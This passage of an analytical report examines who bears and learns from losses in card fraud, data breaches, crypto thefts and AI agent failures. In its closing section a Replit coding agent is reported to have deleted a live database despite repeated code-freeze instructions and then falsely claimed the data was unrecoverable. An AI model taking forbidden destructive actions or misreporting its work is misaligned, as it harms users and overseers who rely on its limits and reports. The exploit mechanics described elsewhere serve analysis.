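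These protections mostly cover payments the customer did not authorize. People whom fraudsters tricked into sending money often recovered nothing. Britain narrowed this gap with a reimbursement rule in 2024. The gap matters again when people give an AI agent permission to pay.

### Does whoever pays for fraud learn to stop it?

PayPal is the best evidence for this idea, but its failed competitors also had every reason to stop fraud. Looking only at PayPal makes learning seem more reliable than it was. Learning from losses requires enough money to keep going while working out what is wrong, which is hard for a startup and even harder for a person who has lost their savings.

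A firm that bears fraud losses also learns little from them without the right information. PayPal could follow money from one account to another, while a small shop with the same incentive saw only a name, an address and a card number. British banks held most of the records they needed to investigate phantom withdrawals, but they had less incentive to use them because they could make customers bear the losses.

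The networks' liability shifts addressed both problems. They moved the loss towards the issuing bank, which knew the cardholder, and gave the shop a practical way to involve that bank in the purchase. Making shops pay for fraud had given them a reason to want such a system, but no single shop could have built it.

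## Who learned from data breaches, and what did the people exposed receive?

PayPal knew how much fraud cost it because it received the chargebacks. A company that leaks personal data usually isn't charged for the resulting losses in this way. In a data breach, someone gains access to information without permission, perhaps by hacking a database or finding a lost laptop, and any harm tends to occur later and elsewhere.

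### Why the firm that leaks the data seldom meets the cost

Suppose a thief copies customers' Social Security numbers from a shop's database. US lenders use these numbers to identify people, and two years later someone uses one to take out a loan in a customer's name. By then, the number may also have leaked from a hospital and a former employer. The customer can't tell which leak led to the loan, and the lender has no reason to suspect the shop.

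Victims are often in this position. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, reports that identity theft can surface months or even years after the event that made it possible. Sorting it out takes an average of six months and 100 to 200 hours of work. In one US survey, 56% of victims didn't know how the thief had obtained their details, according to Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*

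Other businesses also absorb much of the loss. Romanosky and colleagues cite an estimate that identity thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim in 2005, of which the victim lost $422. Banks, card issuers and merchants bore most of the rest because of refund rules like those for stolen cards.

The remaining harm is spread across many people. If a breach gives each of a million people an extra 1% chance of losing $400, the expected harm is $4 million in total but only $4 per person, which hardly anyone would sue over.

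### Laws that make firms admit to a breach

Before 2003, a US company that discovered a breach could often keep it quiet. That year, California began requiring companies to tell residents when an unauthorized person had acquired, or probably acquired, their unencrypted personal information. Other states copied the law, and by 2018 all 50 had one. The duty depends on where the customer lives, so a shop in Oregon that loses Californians' data has to notify them under California's rules.

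Legislators wanted people to know about breaches so they could take precautions, such as freezing their credit files. A freeze stops new lenders from checking the file and so blocks most loans in that person's name. Legislators also wanted firms to improve their security to avoid an embarrassing announcement. But the basic duty is only to send a notice, so a firm can comply without paying the recipients anything.

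States disagree about how much a notice should reveal. Since 2016, California has required standard headings that cover what happened and how. Massachusetts forbids firms from telling consumers how the breach occurred or how many people it affected. Kesari explains such restrictions as a way to avoid alarming people unnecessarily, but they also keep other firms that might have the same weakness from learning the cause.

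### Did the notices reduce identity theft?

Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They had 800 observations, one for each half-year in each of the 50 states. States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes elsewhere. They also allowed for differences in income, unemployment, population, other fraud and related credit laws.

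Romanosky and colleagues estimated in their published paper that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. In an earlier draft, they estimated a reduction of 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%), worth about $87 million a year.

The 6.1% fall seems to refer to identity theft of every kind. The complaints covered all kinds, including theft that began with a stolen wallet, and the draft applies the percentage to all of them to calculate the savings. If breaches caused 35% of identity theft, the upper estimate the researchers cite, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean a fall of about 17% in theft caused by breaches. That would be a large effect for letters that many people ignored. In one survey, 44% of identity theft victims had disregarded a breach notice. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took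 up free credit monitoring, which alerts people to new activity on their credit files.

The effect may also have been temporary. In the draft, Romanosky and colleagues found a reduction of about 3% one year after adoption, but no clear effect at six or 18 months. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because a law that makes people more aware of identity theft could lead more victims to report it. The researchers tried to account for this using newspaper coverage, and their result held up.

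Kesari later examined about two decades of complaints and separated the laws into individual provisions. For each state that adopted a provision, he combined other states into an artificial comparison state whose record closely matched the real state's before adoption. The estimated effect is the gap between the two records after adoption.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
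| Notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Notify people by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Cover encrypted data if the thief can also decrypt it | −11.5% |
| Let individuals sue | −3.4% |
| Disclose even breaches that the firm considers low-risk | +4.9% |

A state can have several of these provisions, so their effects don't simply add up. Results also varied between states, and the FTC data cover few years for this method. Still, it makes sense that telling regulators and credit agencies would help, because they can do much more than a consumer with a letter. A credit agency can offer to freeze files, and a state attorney general can investigate the company or sue it.

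Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) were more pessimistic in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* They found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no longer-term fall in the misuse of data. The result for breaches is compatible with the other two studies, since a notice could help people protect themselves without making the next breach less likely. The number of breaches is also hard to measure, because a law that reveals hidden breaches can raise the recorded total while the true number falls. But the result for misuse conflicts with the other studies. The laws probably reduced identity theft a little, but the evidence that they made companies' data safer is weaker.

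### Do firms learn from breaches?

Data breaches have often done little financial harm to the firms that suffered them. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach, then recovered. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record. A year later, its quarterly profit was up 47%. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, but its data was still valuable enough for a larger company to buy the firm. From these cases, a manager could reasonably conclude that much better security would cost more than it saved.

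Some firms did spend more on security after the laws arrived, according to a 2007 study that Romanosky and colleagues also cite. Higher spending shows that a firm reacted, but it is weak evidence that the firm fixed the right thing.

The credit reporting agency Equifax is a clearer case of a firm that changed after its own breach. After attackers stole data on about 147 million Americans in 2017, a court settlement required it to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years, with an independent assessor to check its compliance. A security expert told the court that the attack would probably have failed if Equifax had already had these measures, which were industry standards at the time. Much of the knowledge Equifax needed therefore existed before the breach.

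Learning from another firm's breach looks harder still. In its 2025 report, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit that tracks breaches, used an attack on the school software company PowerSchool to warn that a single supplier could expose students at thousands of schools. A similar breach followed at Canvas, a teaching platform with more than 30 million users. The group's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) recounts that Instructure, which owns Canvas, detected unauthorized activity on April 29 and suffered a second intrusion on May 7. The two cases suggest that a well-publicised failure at one supplier doesn't reliably protect another's customers. They can't show that software firms in general ignore each other's breaches, because a breach that a firm prevents leaves no public record.

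### Notices that leave out the cause

A firm can learn more from another firm's breach if it knows how the attackers got in. Readers who learn that the attackers used a stolen supplier password can check their own suppliers' access, but they can't tell what to check from a notice that reads only "We experienced a security incident."

Most data breach notices no longer explain how the breach happened. In 2020, almost all notices gave the root cause, according to NetSec.news' *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025*, which draws on figures from the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), a nonprofit that helps victims. Carrier Management (2025) reported that 65% of notices gave no cause in the first half of 2024, rising to 69% a year later. In the first half of 2026, 76% left out details of the attack method, the highest share the ITRC has recorded, according to its *Malicious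 Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reports a smaller gap, probably in large part because it sorts breaches into broad types such as "hacking", and a notice can mention hacking without explaining how the hackers got in. In the first half of 2026, it could not determine the cause of 34% of breaches from the public record, up from 23% in 2022. Some of the increase comes from state agencies that publish a summary table instead of the full letter. But even among breaches with a public letter, the share without an identifiable cause has more than doubled since 2022.

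Regulators may know more than they publish. Thirty-six states require companies to report breaches to an agency, but only 21 make the reports public. Alabama, for example, requires a summary of how the breach happened, and companies can mark their submissions confidential. Firms may also exchange technical details privately, sometimes with legal protection, but a small business that isn't part of those exchanges has little to learn from besides the public notice.

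Even the size of a breach can be unclear. The filings on Canvas confirm about 18,400 affected people, but one also includes the attackers' figure of 275 million, which nobody has independently verified.

### Equifax, from breach to payment

Equifax announced its breach on September 7, 2017. The company compiles files on people's borrowing and sells them to lenders, so many of the victims had never chosen to give it their data. The stolen records included 145.5 million Social Security numbers, along with names, dates of birth and addresses.

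More than 300 class actions, lawsuits in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, followed. Equifax argued that nobody could plausibly prove their injuries came from this breach rather than another. The judge let the main negligence claims proceed anyway, and the parties presented a settlement in July 2019. Its terms are in the order that approved it, *In re: Equifax Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2020).

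Equifax agreed to pay $380.5 million into a fund, or about $2.59 per person exposed, before legal fees and administration. It promised up to $125 million more if the fund couldn't cover people's documented losses. People who could show losses "fairly traceable" to the breach could claim up to $20,000. They could also claim $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent dealing with the breach, within an overall limit of $38 million.

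Everyone exposed could choose four years of free credit monitoring. People who already had monitoring could ask for cash instead, which news reports put at $125. But the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people $125 each, or roughly one in 600 of those exposed. Millions of people visited the claims website in the first week. By the end of July, the Nebraska Attorney General's *Equifax FAQs* (2019) was warning that anyone who chose the money would receive "nowhere near" $125.

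Appeals delayed the payments. According to Equifax (2022), they began on December 19, 2022, more than five years after the company announced the breach. NBC4's *Equifax breach payments start going out* collected reports from recipients, many of whom said they got $5.21, while others reported amounts from $2.64 to $22.82. Some received a further payment in late 2024, when the administrator distributed the remaining money. Equifax (2024) puts the total for the cash alternative, out-of-pocket losses and lost time at about $70 million, which works out at 48 cents for each person exposed.

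Whether $5.21 was too little depends on what it was for. Equifax says that Chinese military hackers stole the data and that there is no evidence anyone has sold or used it. If so, most recipients had suffered worry and inconvenience rather than identity theft, and the larger payments were for people with real losses. But those people had to link their losses to Equifax, which is difficult in cases of identity theft.

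The free monitoring had a higher nominal value, since four years of it would cost about $1,200 at the retail price of $24.99 a month. But by December 2019, just over 3.3 million people had claimed it, around 2% of those eligible. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *In re Equifax Inc. Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, which argues for two people who objected to the settlement, calls the monitoring "nearly worthless". The objectors lived in Washington, DC, and Utah, and argued that the law there offered $2,000 and $1,500 per person. The appeal court upheld the settlement, partly because the consumers might have won less at trial.

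### Who can sue over a leak?

To bring a claim in a US federal court, a person needs a concrete injury that has already happened or is imminent and is traceable to the defendant. People whose data leaked but whose identities haven't been stolen may struggle to meet this test. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2021) decided that the Equifax victims met it because the stolen information was so sensitive that they faced a substantial risk of identity theft. The time and money they spent on precautions also counted, but only because the risk was serious enough. Later that month, the Supreme Court set a stricter standard in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, ruling that a risk of future harm isn't enough by itself to support a claim for damages.

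Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied which breaches lead to federal lawsuits. According to Kesari's summary, they found that firms are more likely to be sued when consumers suffer financial harm, and less likely when they offer free credit monitoring. Monitoring may therefore protect the company as well as its customers, though firms that offer it could also differ in other ways.

More recent settlements still depend on proof of loss. In 2025, AT&T agreed to pay $177 million over two breaches it had disclosed the year before. Customers with documented losses linked to the breaches could claim up to $5,000 for one and $2,500 for the other. Those without proof could ask for a share of what remained.

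### Who came out ahead?

The consumers' lawyers in the Equifax case received $77.5 million, about a fifth of the initial fund and slightly more than the total Equifax reports for cash claims. Without a class action, though, most victims would probably have received nothing, because few people can afford to sue alone over a small or uncertain loss.

Credit-monitoring firms gained customers. The settlement fund paid Experian, one of Equifax's main rivals, a specially negotiated price to monitor the files of everyone who signed up. Equifax agreed to provide up to six more years of monitoring at its own expense.

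Security vendors probably benefited from Equifax's overhaul of its security and technology, which the company says cost more than $1.5 billion. Equifax gives no breakdown, so some of that money may have gone to its own staff or to general computing. There is less evidence that insurers benefited. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, suggests that firms may accept the risk of an attack and buy insurance against the liability. Insurers collect premiums from these firms but also pay their claims, so they may or may not profit overall.

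Some people profited from knowing about a breach before the public did. Kesari cites research that found signs of insider trading before breach announcements, when traders could expect the share price to fall.

Criminals can profit from a breach without using the data for identity theft. In May 2026, Instructure paid the Canvas attackers to return and destroy the data they had taken. Criminals also collect and recirculate records from earlier breaches, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025), so a victim's risk may outlast four years of free monitoring.

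Regulators gained money and information. They reached a related $575 million settlement with Equifax, according to EPIC's *Federal Court Upholds Settlement Requiring Equifax to Pay for Data Breach* (2021). They agreed to use the class action's fund to repay consumers, so the two totals overlap. State attorneys general had already obtained $148 million from Uber in 2018 over a data breach. The reports that companies must now file could also show regulators which weaknesses keep recurring, if the companies explain what went wrong.

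## Who learned from crypto exploits?

Crypto thefts tend to leave far more public evidence than data breaches do. Many exploit smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, which is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract holds money and pays it out according to its code. A lending contract, for example, can take deposits, make loans and charge interest without a bank. Such services are usually called decentralised finance, or DeFi.

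Developers usually publish a contract's code so that users can check it, and the ledger shows every payment. If a thief empties a contract, its developers, their rivals and other thieves can all study the theft within minutes. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) used these records in their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") to examine 181 DeFi incidents between April 2018 and April 2022, in which people lost at least $3.24 billion.

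Getting the money back is much harder. Nobody can reverse an ordinary blockchain payment the way a bank reverses a card payment, and the people behind a contract may be anonymous or lack the money to repay its users. Crypto therefore gives some idea of what happens when everyone can learn from a failure at once but few victims can count on a refund.

### The DAO

The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. On June 17, an attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million.

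*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations like the DAO, describes the method as reentrancy. Suppose an attacker has 10 coins in a contract and asks to withdraw them. The contract sends the coins before reducing the attacker's balance. But the recipient is a program that responds to the payment by requesting another withdrawal. The balance still reads 10, so the contract pays again, and this can continue until the money runs out. The fix is to reduce the balance before sending anything.

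Programmers had publicly described this flaw about a week before the theft. On June 12, a founder of the company that wrote the DAO's code assured investors that no money was at risk. Even if the team had been worried, it would have struggled to fix the code in time, because changing it required a two-week investor vote.

The DAO's rules locked the stolen ether for about four weeks, and volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. On July 20, most of the Ethereum community took the unusual step of switching to a new version of the ledger, which moved the ether into a contract that refunded investors. Opponents kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the coins.

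Later victims couldn't rely on similar help. The DAO held about 14% of all ether, so many people deciding whether to change the ledger had a stake in the result. In November 2017, a user accidentally locked more than 500,000 ether belonging to customers of the wallet company Parity. Parity's supporters proposed another change to the ledger, but Ethereum never adopted it.

Developers learned the technical lesson, and free code libraries now include a standard guard against reentrancy. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) found that reentrancy fell from about 6% of the problems auditors reported in 2022 to about 3% in 2025. But 14 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026 still used it, at a cost of $256 million, even though the free fix was already several years old.

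### Nomad and the copied transaction

Nomad ran a bridge, a service that lets people move assets between blockchains by locking them on one and issuing equivalents on the other. During an upgrade, its developers accidentally set the contract to accept withdrawal requests without proof that they were genuine. On August 1, 2022, someone used the mistake to take money out.

Other people saw the transaction on the public ledger, copied it, replaced the thief's address with their own and sent it again, without needing to understand the flaw. Within hours, hundreds of addresses had taken about $190 million. The crypto exchange Coinbase estimated that copycats controlled nearly 90% of these addresses and took about $88 million, almost half of the total.

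The attack method therefore spread to strangers before Nomad could apply a fix. Other projects have also been slow to react. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of the attacked projects in their survey had an emergency pause, which stops a contract from paying out. Only 51 used it within two days, and only one within the first hour.

Some people who took money from Nomad were trying to protect it, and others may have worried about prosecution. Nomad offered to let them keep 10% if they returned the rest. Nomad recovered about a fifth of what it had lost.

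### Why thieves could keep robbing copies of Compound

Nomad had hours to respond, but projects that copied the lending service Compound had months. Compound let anyone reuse its code, and many small teams launched their own versions. The code contained a rounding flaw that was dangerous only in a market with almost no deposits.

Here is a simplified attack. A project opens a market for a new coin, and the attacker deposits a tiny amount in exchange for two shares. He then gives the market $1 million, which makes each share appear to be worth $500,000. Using the shares as security, he borrows $300,000 of other people's money from the project's other markets. Finally, he withdraws $999,999 of his million. The contract should take 1.999998 shares in return, but it rounds down and takes only one. The remaining share secures the $300,000 loan but is now worth $1.

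The attacker can also borrow the first million and repay it in the same transaction. Thieves used versions of this method at least five times in 18 months.

| Date | Project | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Hundred Finance | $7.4 million |
| June 2023 | Midas Capital | $0.6 million |
| November 2023 | Onyx | $2.1 million |
| May 2024 | Sonne Finance | $20 million |
| September 2024 | Onyx again | $3.8 million |

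The second Onyx theft also involved a flaw in Onyx's own code. But security firms had publicly explained the rounding problem after the first theft at Hundred, and the remedy was cheap. Before letting anyone borrow against a new coin, a project could deposit some of it and lock the shares away permanently, so that the market was never empty.

Sonne's team knew this and had previously opened new markets safely by adding deposits before letting people borrow against them. In May 2024, it scheduled the steps for a new market as separate transactions, which anybody could trigger after a two-day waiting period. The attacker triggered them first, while the market was still empty. A security researcher who noticed the theft reportedly saved another $6.5 million by depositing about $100 worth of the market's coin.

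Knowing the lesson wasn't enough to protect Sonne, because its safeguard depended on people doing things in the right order. Compound's code was safe in its own markets because they weren't empty, but a team could copy all the code without copying that condition. Compound also had no complete list of its copiers, so it couldn't warn them all directly.

Small teams also have to decide which warnings to act on. Beyer cites research on 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers exploited fewer than 2% of them, so ignoring a warning usually does no harm.

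### How common are repeat attacks?

Zhou and colleagues compared 173 vulnerable contracts and found 31 that exactly matched another in the set. They concluded that a comparison with known cases could have exposed these 31 before the attacks. But one incident can involve many contracts, so that number overstates how often attackers exploited identical code in separate projects. When the researchers counted only one contract per incident, they found 3 exact matches and 27 with code that was at least 80% similar.

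These counts leave out copies that attackers never robbed, so they can't show how often a warning worked. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) describes an earlier study that tracked 116 known flaws across 16 copies of two blockchain projects. Thirteen of the copies still had at least one unpatched flaw.

Sometimes a second project has almost no time to react. On July 20, 2023, attackers exploited the same faulty function in two projects, Utopia and FFIST, seven hours apart. The function gave tiny amounts of a token to supposedly random addresses by setting each address's balance to one unit. An attacker could choose a transfer that made the function pick the project's own trading pool. The pool then appeared to have almost no tokens left, which drove up the token's price, and the attacker sold tokens to the pool for nearly everything else it held.

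In *DeFiScreener*, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders could have used those seven hours to search for other copies. Their software compares a project's functions with code from past thefts. In a test on 207 real attacks, it caught 98.55% of the vulnerable cases, and about one in six of its alarms was false. But thieves can run the same kind of search, and AI systems that exploit contracts could leave defenders even less time. After finding a vulnerable copy, someone must also reach its developers and persuade them to act.

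The survey of attacks on DAOs recommends reusing code that has already survived audits and years of use, though combining pieces from different sources has caused at least two hacks. A small team that wrote its own lending service would probably make new mistakes. Copying becomes more dangerous when a team doesn't follow what happens to the original code afterward.

### Bybit, Binance and thefts that start with people

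On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit, by Beyer's count. Bybit used software from a company called Safe to approve transfers from its reserves. The thieves broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the approval page, so Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer while they signed one that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

Radiant Capital, a DeFi lending project, lost $50 million in a similar way four months before the Bybit theft. It reported that malware had shown its developers harmless transactions while they signed malicious ones. Checking the exact transaction on a separate device was an obvious precaution, and would probably have exposed the theft at Bybit. But signing devices often displayed transactions in a hard-to-read form, so even someone who had followed the Radiant case might have approved the transfer.

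Bybit told customers within hours that it could cover the loss. Within about three days, it had borrowed and bought enough ether to replace what was missing. The thieves kept almost all of the stolen money, and by April 2025 Bybit reported that only about 4% was frozen.

The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. On October 29, 2026, thieves took more than four times as much from Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and the FBI again blamed TraderTraitor, according to CNA's *Binance says it has covered 90% of losses from $6.3 billion hack* (2026). North Korea denies involvement.

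In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) describes the attack. In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. The company detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, they approached another engineer about a fake job, interviewed him several times and sent him a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers, and they carried out the theft nine days later.

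Binance had treated the June infection as an attack it had stopped, but the infection gave the thieves information that may have helped them choose their next target. Binance published a report on November 3, so other exchanges could read about this within a week. The blockchain shows where stolen money went but not how a thief got the keys, so in this type of theft outsiders depend on the victim to explain the cause, much as they do after a data breach.

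Beyer attributes 44% of losses from 2022 to early 2026 to stolen keys, phishing and other ways of deceiving people. Bybit accounts for almost all of the phishing losses, so the figures are weak evidence that thieves generally turned to deceiving people once developers had improved their code.

Total losses haven't fallen as the lessons accumulated. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) reports losses of $8.74 billion in 2026 by early November, compared with $2.51 billion in all of 2025. Excluding each year's largest theft, losses still rose from roughly $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion. The amount of money available to steal changes from year to year, so rising losses don't prove that security got worse.

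### Do audits prevent thefts?

Many projects pay a security firm to audit their smart contracts before launch. These audits should be one of the main ways that lessons from past exploits reach new code, because auditors have seen how other projects failed.

Zhou and colleagues matched 776 DeFi projects with records of audits and attacks. Attackers had hit 4.1% of the audited projects (23 of 563) and 15.5% of the unaudited ones (33 of 213). This suggests that audits help, but careful teams may be more likely both to buy an audit and to take other precautions. The audit records also date from after the attacks, so some victims may have hired an auditor only after they were attacked, which would make audits look less effective than they are. The researchers call their result a rough approximation.

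In Beyer's figures, 105 of the 218 thefts (48%) between January 2022 and March 2026 hit projects that had received at least one public audit. Almost three-quarters of the projects in the earlier study had been audited. If that was also true of projects in Beyer's period, audited projects made up a smaller share of the victims than of the industry.

The money lost by audited projects is also a poor guide to how well audits work. Beyer, who works for an audit firm, puts it at about $1.67 billion in 2025. All thefts other than Bybit came to $0.92 billion that year, so the audited total must include Bybit. That theft began with a hacked laptop at another company, which an audit of Bybit's contracts could not have found. Audits seem useful against known mistakes in code, but customers may mistake them for a judgement on the whole business.

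### The businesses that grew out of the losses

Auditors sell what they have learned from other people's failures. The 22 firms in Beyer's data published 2,526 findings in 2022 and 7,412 in 2024, although much of the increase came from more firms making their reports public. Auditors who miss a flaw don't usually repay users. One exception is Sherlock, which sold audits with cover against mistakes. It accepted a $4.5 million claim after thieves took $197 million from Euler, a lending service whose code it had reviewed.

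Projects also offer bug bounties, payments to researchers who report a flaw instead of exploiting it. The bridge Wormhole lost about $320 million in February 2022. Later that month, a researcher reported a different flaw, and Wormhole paid him $10 million. Immunefi, the platform that handled the report, earns a fee on top of such payments. A bounty lets a project learn about a flaw before anyone loses money, but only a project with money can offer a large one. Many of the small copies of Compound could not match what a thief could take.

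Tracing firms follow stolen coins across the ledger and sell the results to exchanges, banks and police. One of the best known, Chainalysis, started in 2014 and helped look for bitcoin missing from Mt. Gox, a failed exchange in Tokyo. Investors valued Chainalysis at $8.6 billion in 2022, two years before Mt. Gox's customers began to get their bitcoin back.

Volunteers provide some of the fastest help. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes SEAL 911, a hotline that connects projects under attack with experienced security researchers. In May 2025, it helped a project called Cork pause its remaining markets within about an hour, though the thief had already emptied one. Because a rescuer who moves endangered money can look like a thief, the group behind the hotline also wrote a safe harbour agreement. Projects that sign it promise in advance not to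 pursue people who take money in good faith and return it, but the promise doesn't bind prosecutors.

### What did victims get back?

Victims can get money back from the thief, from a company that covers the loss, or from people with the power to change the ledger. Results have varied widely in the best-known cases.

| Case | Loss | What users got back | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox (2014) | 850,000 bitcoin | About a fifth of their coins, starting in 2024 | Bankruptcy and a court-approved plan |
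| The DAO (2016) | $60 million | Nearly everything | Ethereum changed its ledger |
| Poly Network (2021) | $611 million | Nearly everything | The attacker returned it |
| Nomad (2022) | $190 million | About a fifth | Some of those who took money returned it |
| Euler (2023) | $197 million | Nearly everything that was recoverable | The attacker returned it after negotiations |
| Cetus (2025) | $220 million | At least $162 million | The network froze it, then voted to recover it |
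| Bybit (2025) | $1.44 billion | Everything | The company paid |
| Binance (2026) | $6.3 billion | Everything, according to the company | The company paid |

These famous cases turned out much better than most. The security firm Blockaid examined 60 attacks that took a total of $1.18 billion, and victims had recovered only 0.8% of the money, or about $9 million, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies*. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, and victims may still recover more, but the low rate suggests that most shouldn't expect thieves to return much.

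Part of the problem is that thieves can move money faster than projects can stop them. In Blockaid's sample, the thieves moved the money in a median of 17 minutes. Elem and Talmon found that projects typically needed about 30 minutes to stop an attack when a few people held emergency keys, 60 to 90 minutes when a committee decided, and days when everyone voted. Votes can still help once someone has frozen the money. After the Cetus theft, the operators of the Sui blockchain blocked two of the attacker's addresses, and holders of 90.9% of the voting stake later approved the recovery.

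The power to freeze a thief's money can also be used against an honest user, which is one reason many blockchains avoid it. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 networks that found active freezing functions in only 16.

Customers of large exchanges have done better because the company can repay them even if the thief keeps everything. Binance had replaced 98% of the missing assets by November 3, five days after the theft (Altus, 2026, *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist*). The final loss should be smaller than Binance's $6.3 billion estimate, which includes roughly $3 billion in frozen assets (EconoTimes, *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets*).

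Binance paid partly from an emergency fund it had set up to protect users. Stone (2026), in *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack*, reports that Binance withdrew 7,499 bitcoin, about half of the fund, and set no date for replacing them. They were worth about $580 million at early November prices, or roughly a sixth of the money that remained unfrozen. Binance's other resources mattered much more than the fund, and a smaller exchange might not have had them.

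The bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox did not learn from its losses. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2014, saying it had lost 750,000 of its customers' bitcoin and 100,000 of its own. It later found about 200,000 in an old wallet, and some of these went to creditors in July 2024. The trustee had roughly 142,000 bitcoin to distribute, or 19% of what customers had lost. But the price had risen from about $550 to about $60,000, so 19% of a bitcoin was worth $11,400, and many customers received far more in dollars than their coins had been worth when the exchange failed. They also owed this to creditors who had campaigned for repayment in coins, since the original bankruptcy would have fixed their claims at 2014 prices.

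## What have users of AI agents lost, and what did they get back?

When an AI agent wastes someone's money or deletes their files, the evidence is usually in private records, so what the public knows depends on who chose to report the loss. By contrast, anyone can look up how much thieves took from Nomad or Euler.

### What the Agent Incident Registry can count

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable web page and a word-for-word quotation describing the event, and they excluded another 52 leads that didn't meet this requirement. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't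 show how often two people working separately would agree.

The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. Somebody suffered real harm in 81 of them, or 24%. The analysis leaves out many records in which no agent did anything harmful, such as those in which an attacker targeted an AI system or a person acted on its bad advice.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
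|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

(The single harmful demonstration, from 2026, ran attacker-controlled code on the computers of 16 people who hadn't agreed to take part.)

The 24% share of records that involve realized harm mostly reflects who publishes, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

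Failures with no attacker look far worse, with real harm in 87 of the 92 across the whole registry. About 44 of those 92 appear to involve physical machines that didn't run on generative AI, but the share is almost as high for generative systems, at 34 of 38. The shares are probably this high because people seldom publicise harmless mistakes. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks and makes 1,000 mistakes, ten of which destroy something. If users report nine of those ten and one near miss, a registry will show harm in 90% of failures, even though only 1% of the mistakes did harm and the risk per task was one in 100,000.

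The registry doesn't show how much users have lost. Kumar and colleagues created a field for the size of each financial loss but left it out of their analysis because so few sources gave a figure. They also had too little information on whether the damage was reversible. The number of records doesn't measure losses either, because one record can cover a single deleted database or a malware campaign with thousands of victims.

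### Replit and the deleted database

Some users have described their losses in detail, including Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025, he spent nine days "vibe coding" an app on Replit, which means he described the software in ordinary language and let an AI agent write it.

According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live app's database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. But the instruction was only text in a conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from deleting the database, which Replit used for both development and the live app.

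The agent's messages then stated that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data himself. According to SaaStr, the agent made the error because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A more trusting user might have given up and lost the data permanently. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim.

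His loss is hard to price. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes the app as a demo and reports that he lost about 100 hours of work in the incident, but in SaaStr's account, 100 hours is the time he had spent before the deletion. Since the data came back, some of that work probably survived.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases, make it easier to restore earlier versions, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. SaaStr thought the separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but that Replit still had no way to enforce a true code freeze. Replit's documentation now tells users how to check that a published app has its own production database.

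In a post that NDTV quoted, Masad promised an investigation and said Replit would refund Lemkin "for the trouble," but he named no amount. A refund of Replit's charges would have covered what Lemkin paid for the tool but not the time he spent on it, while every Replit customer got the safer database at no extra cost.

### An inbox that the user couldn't save from her phone

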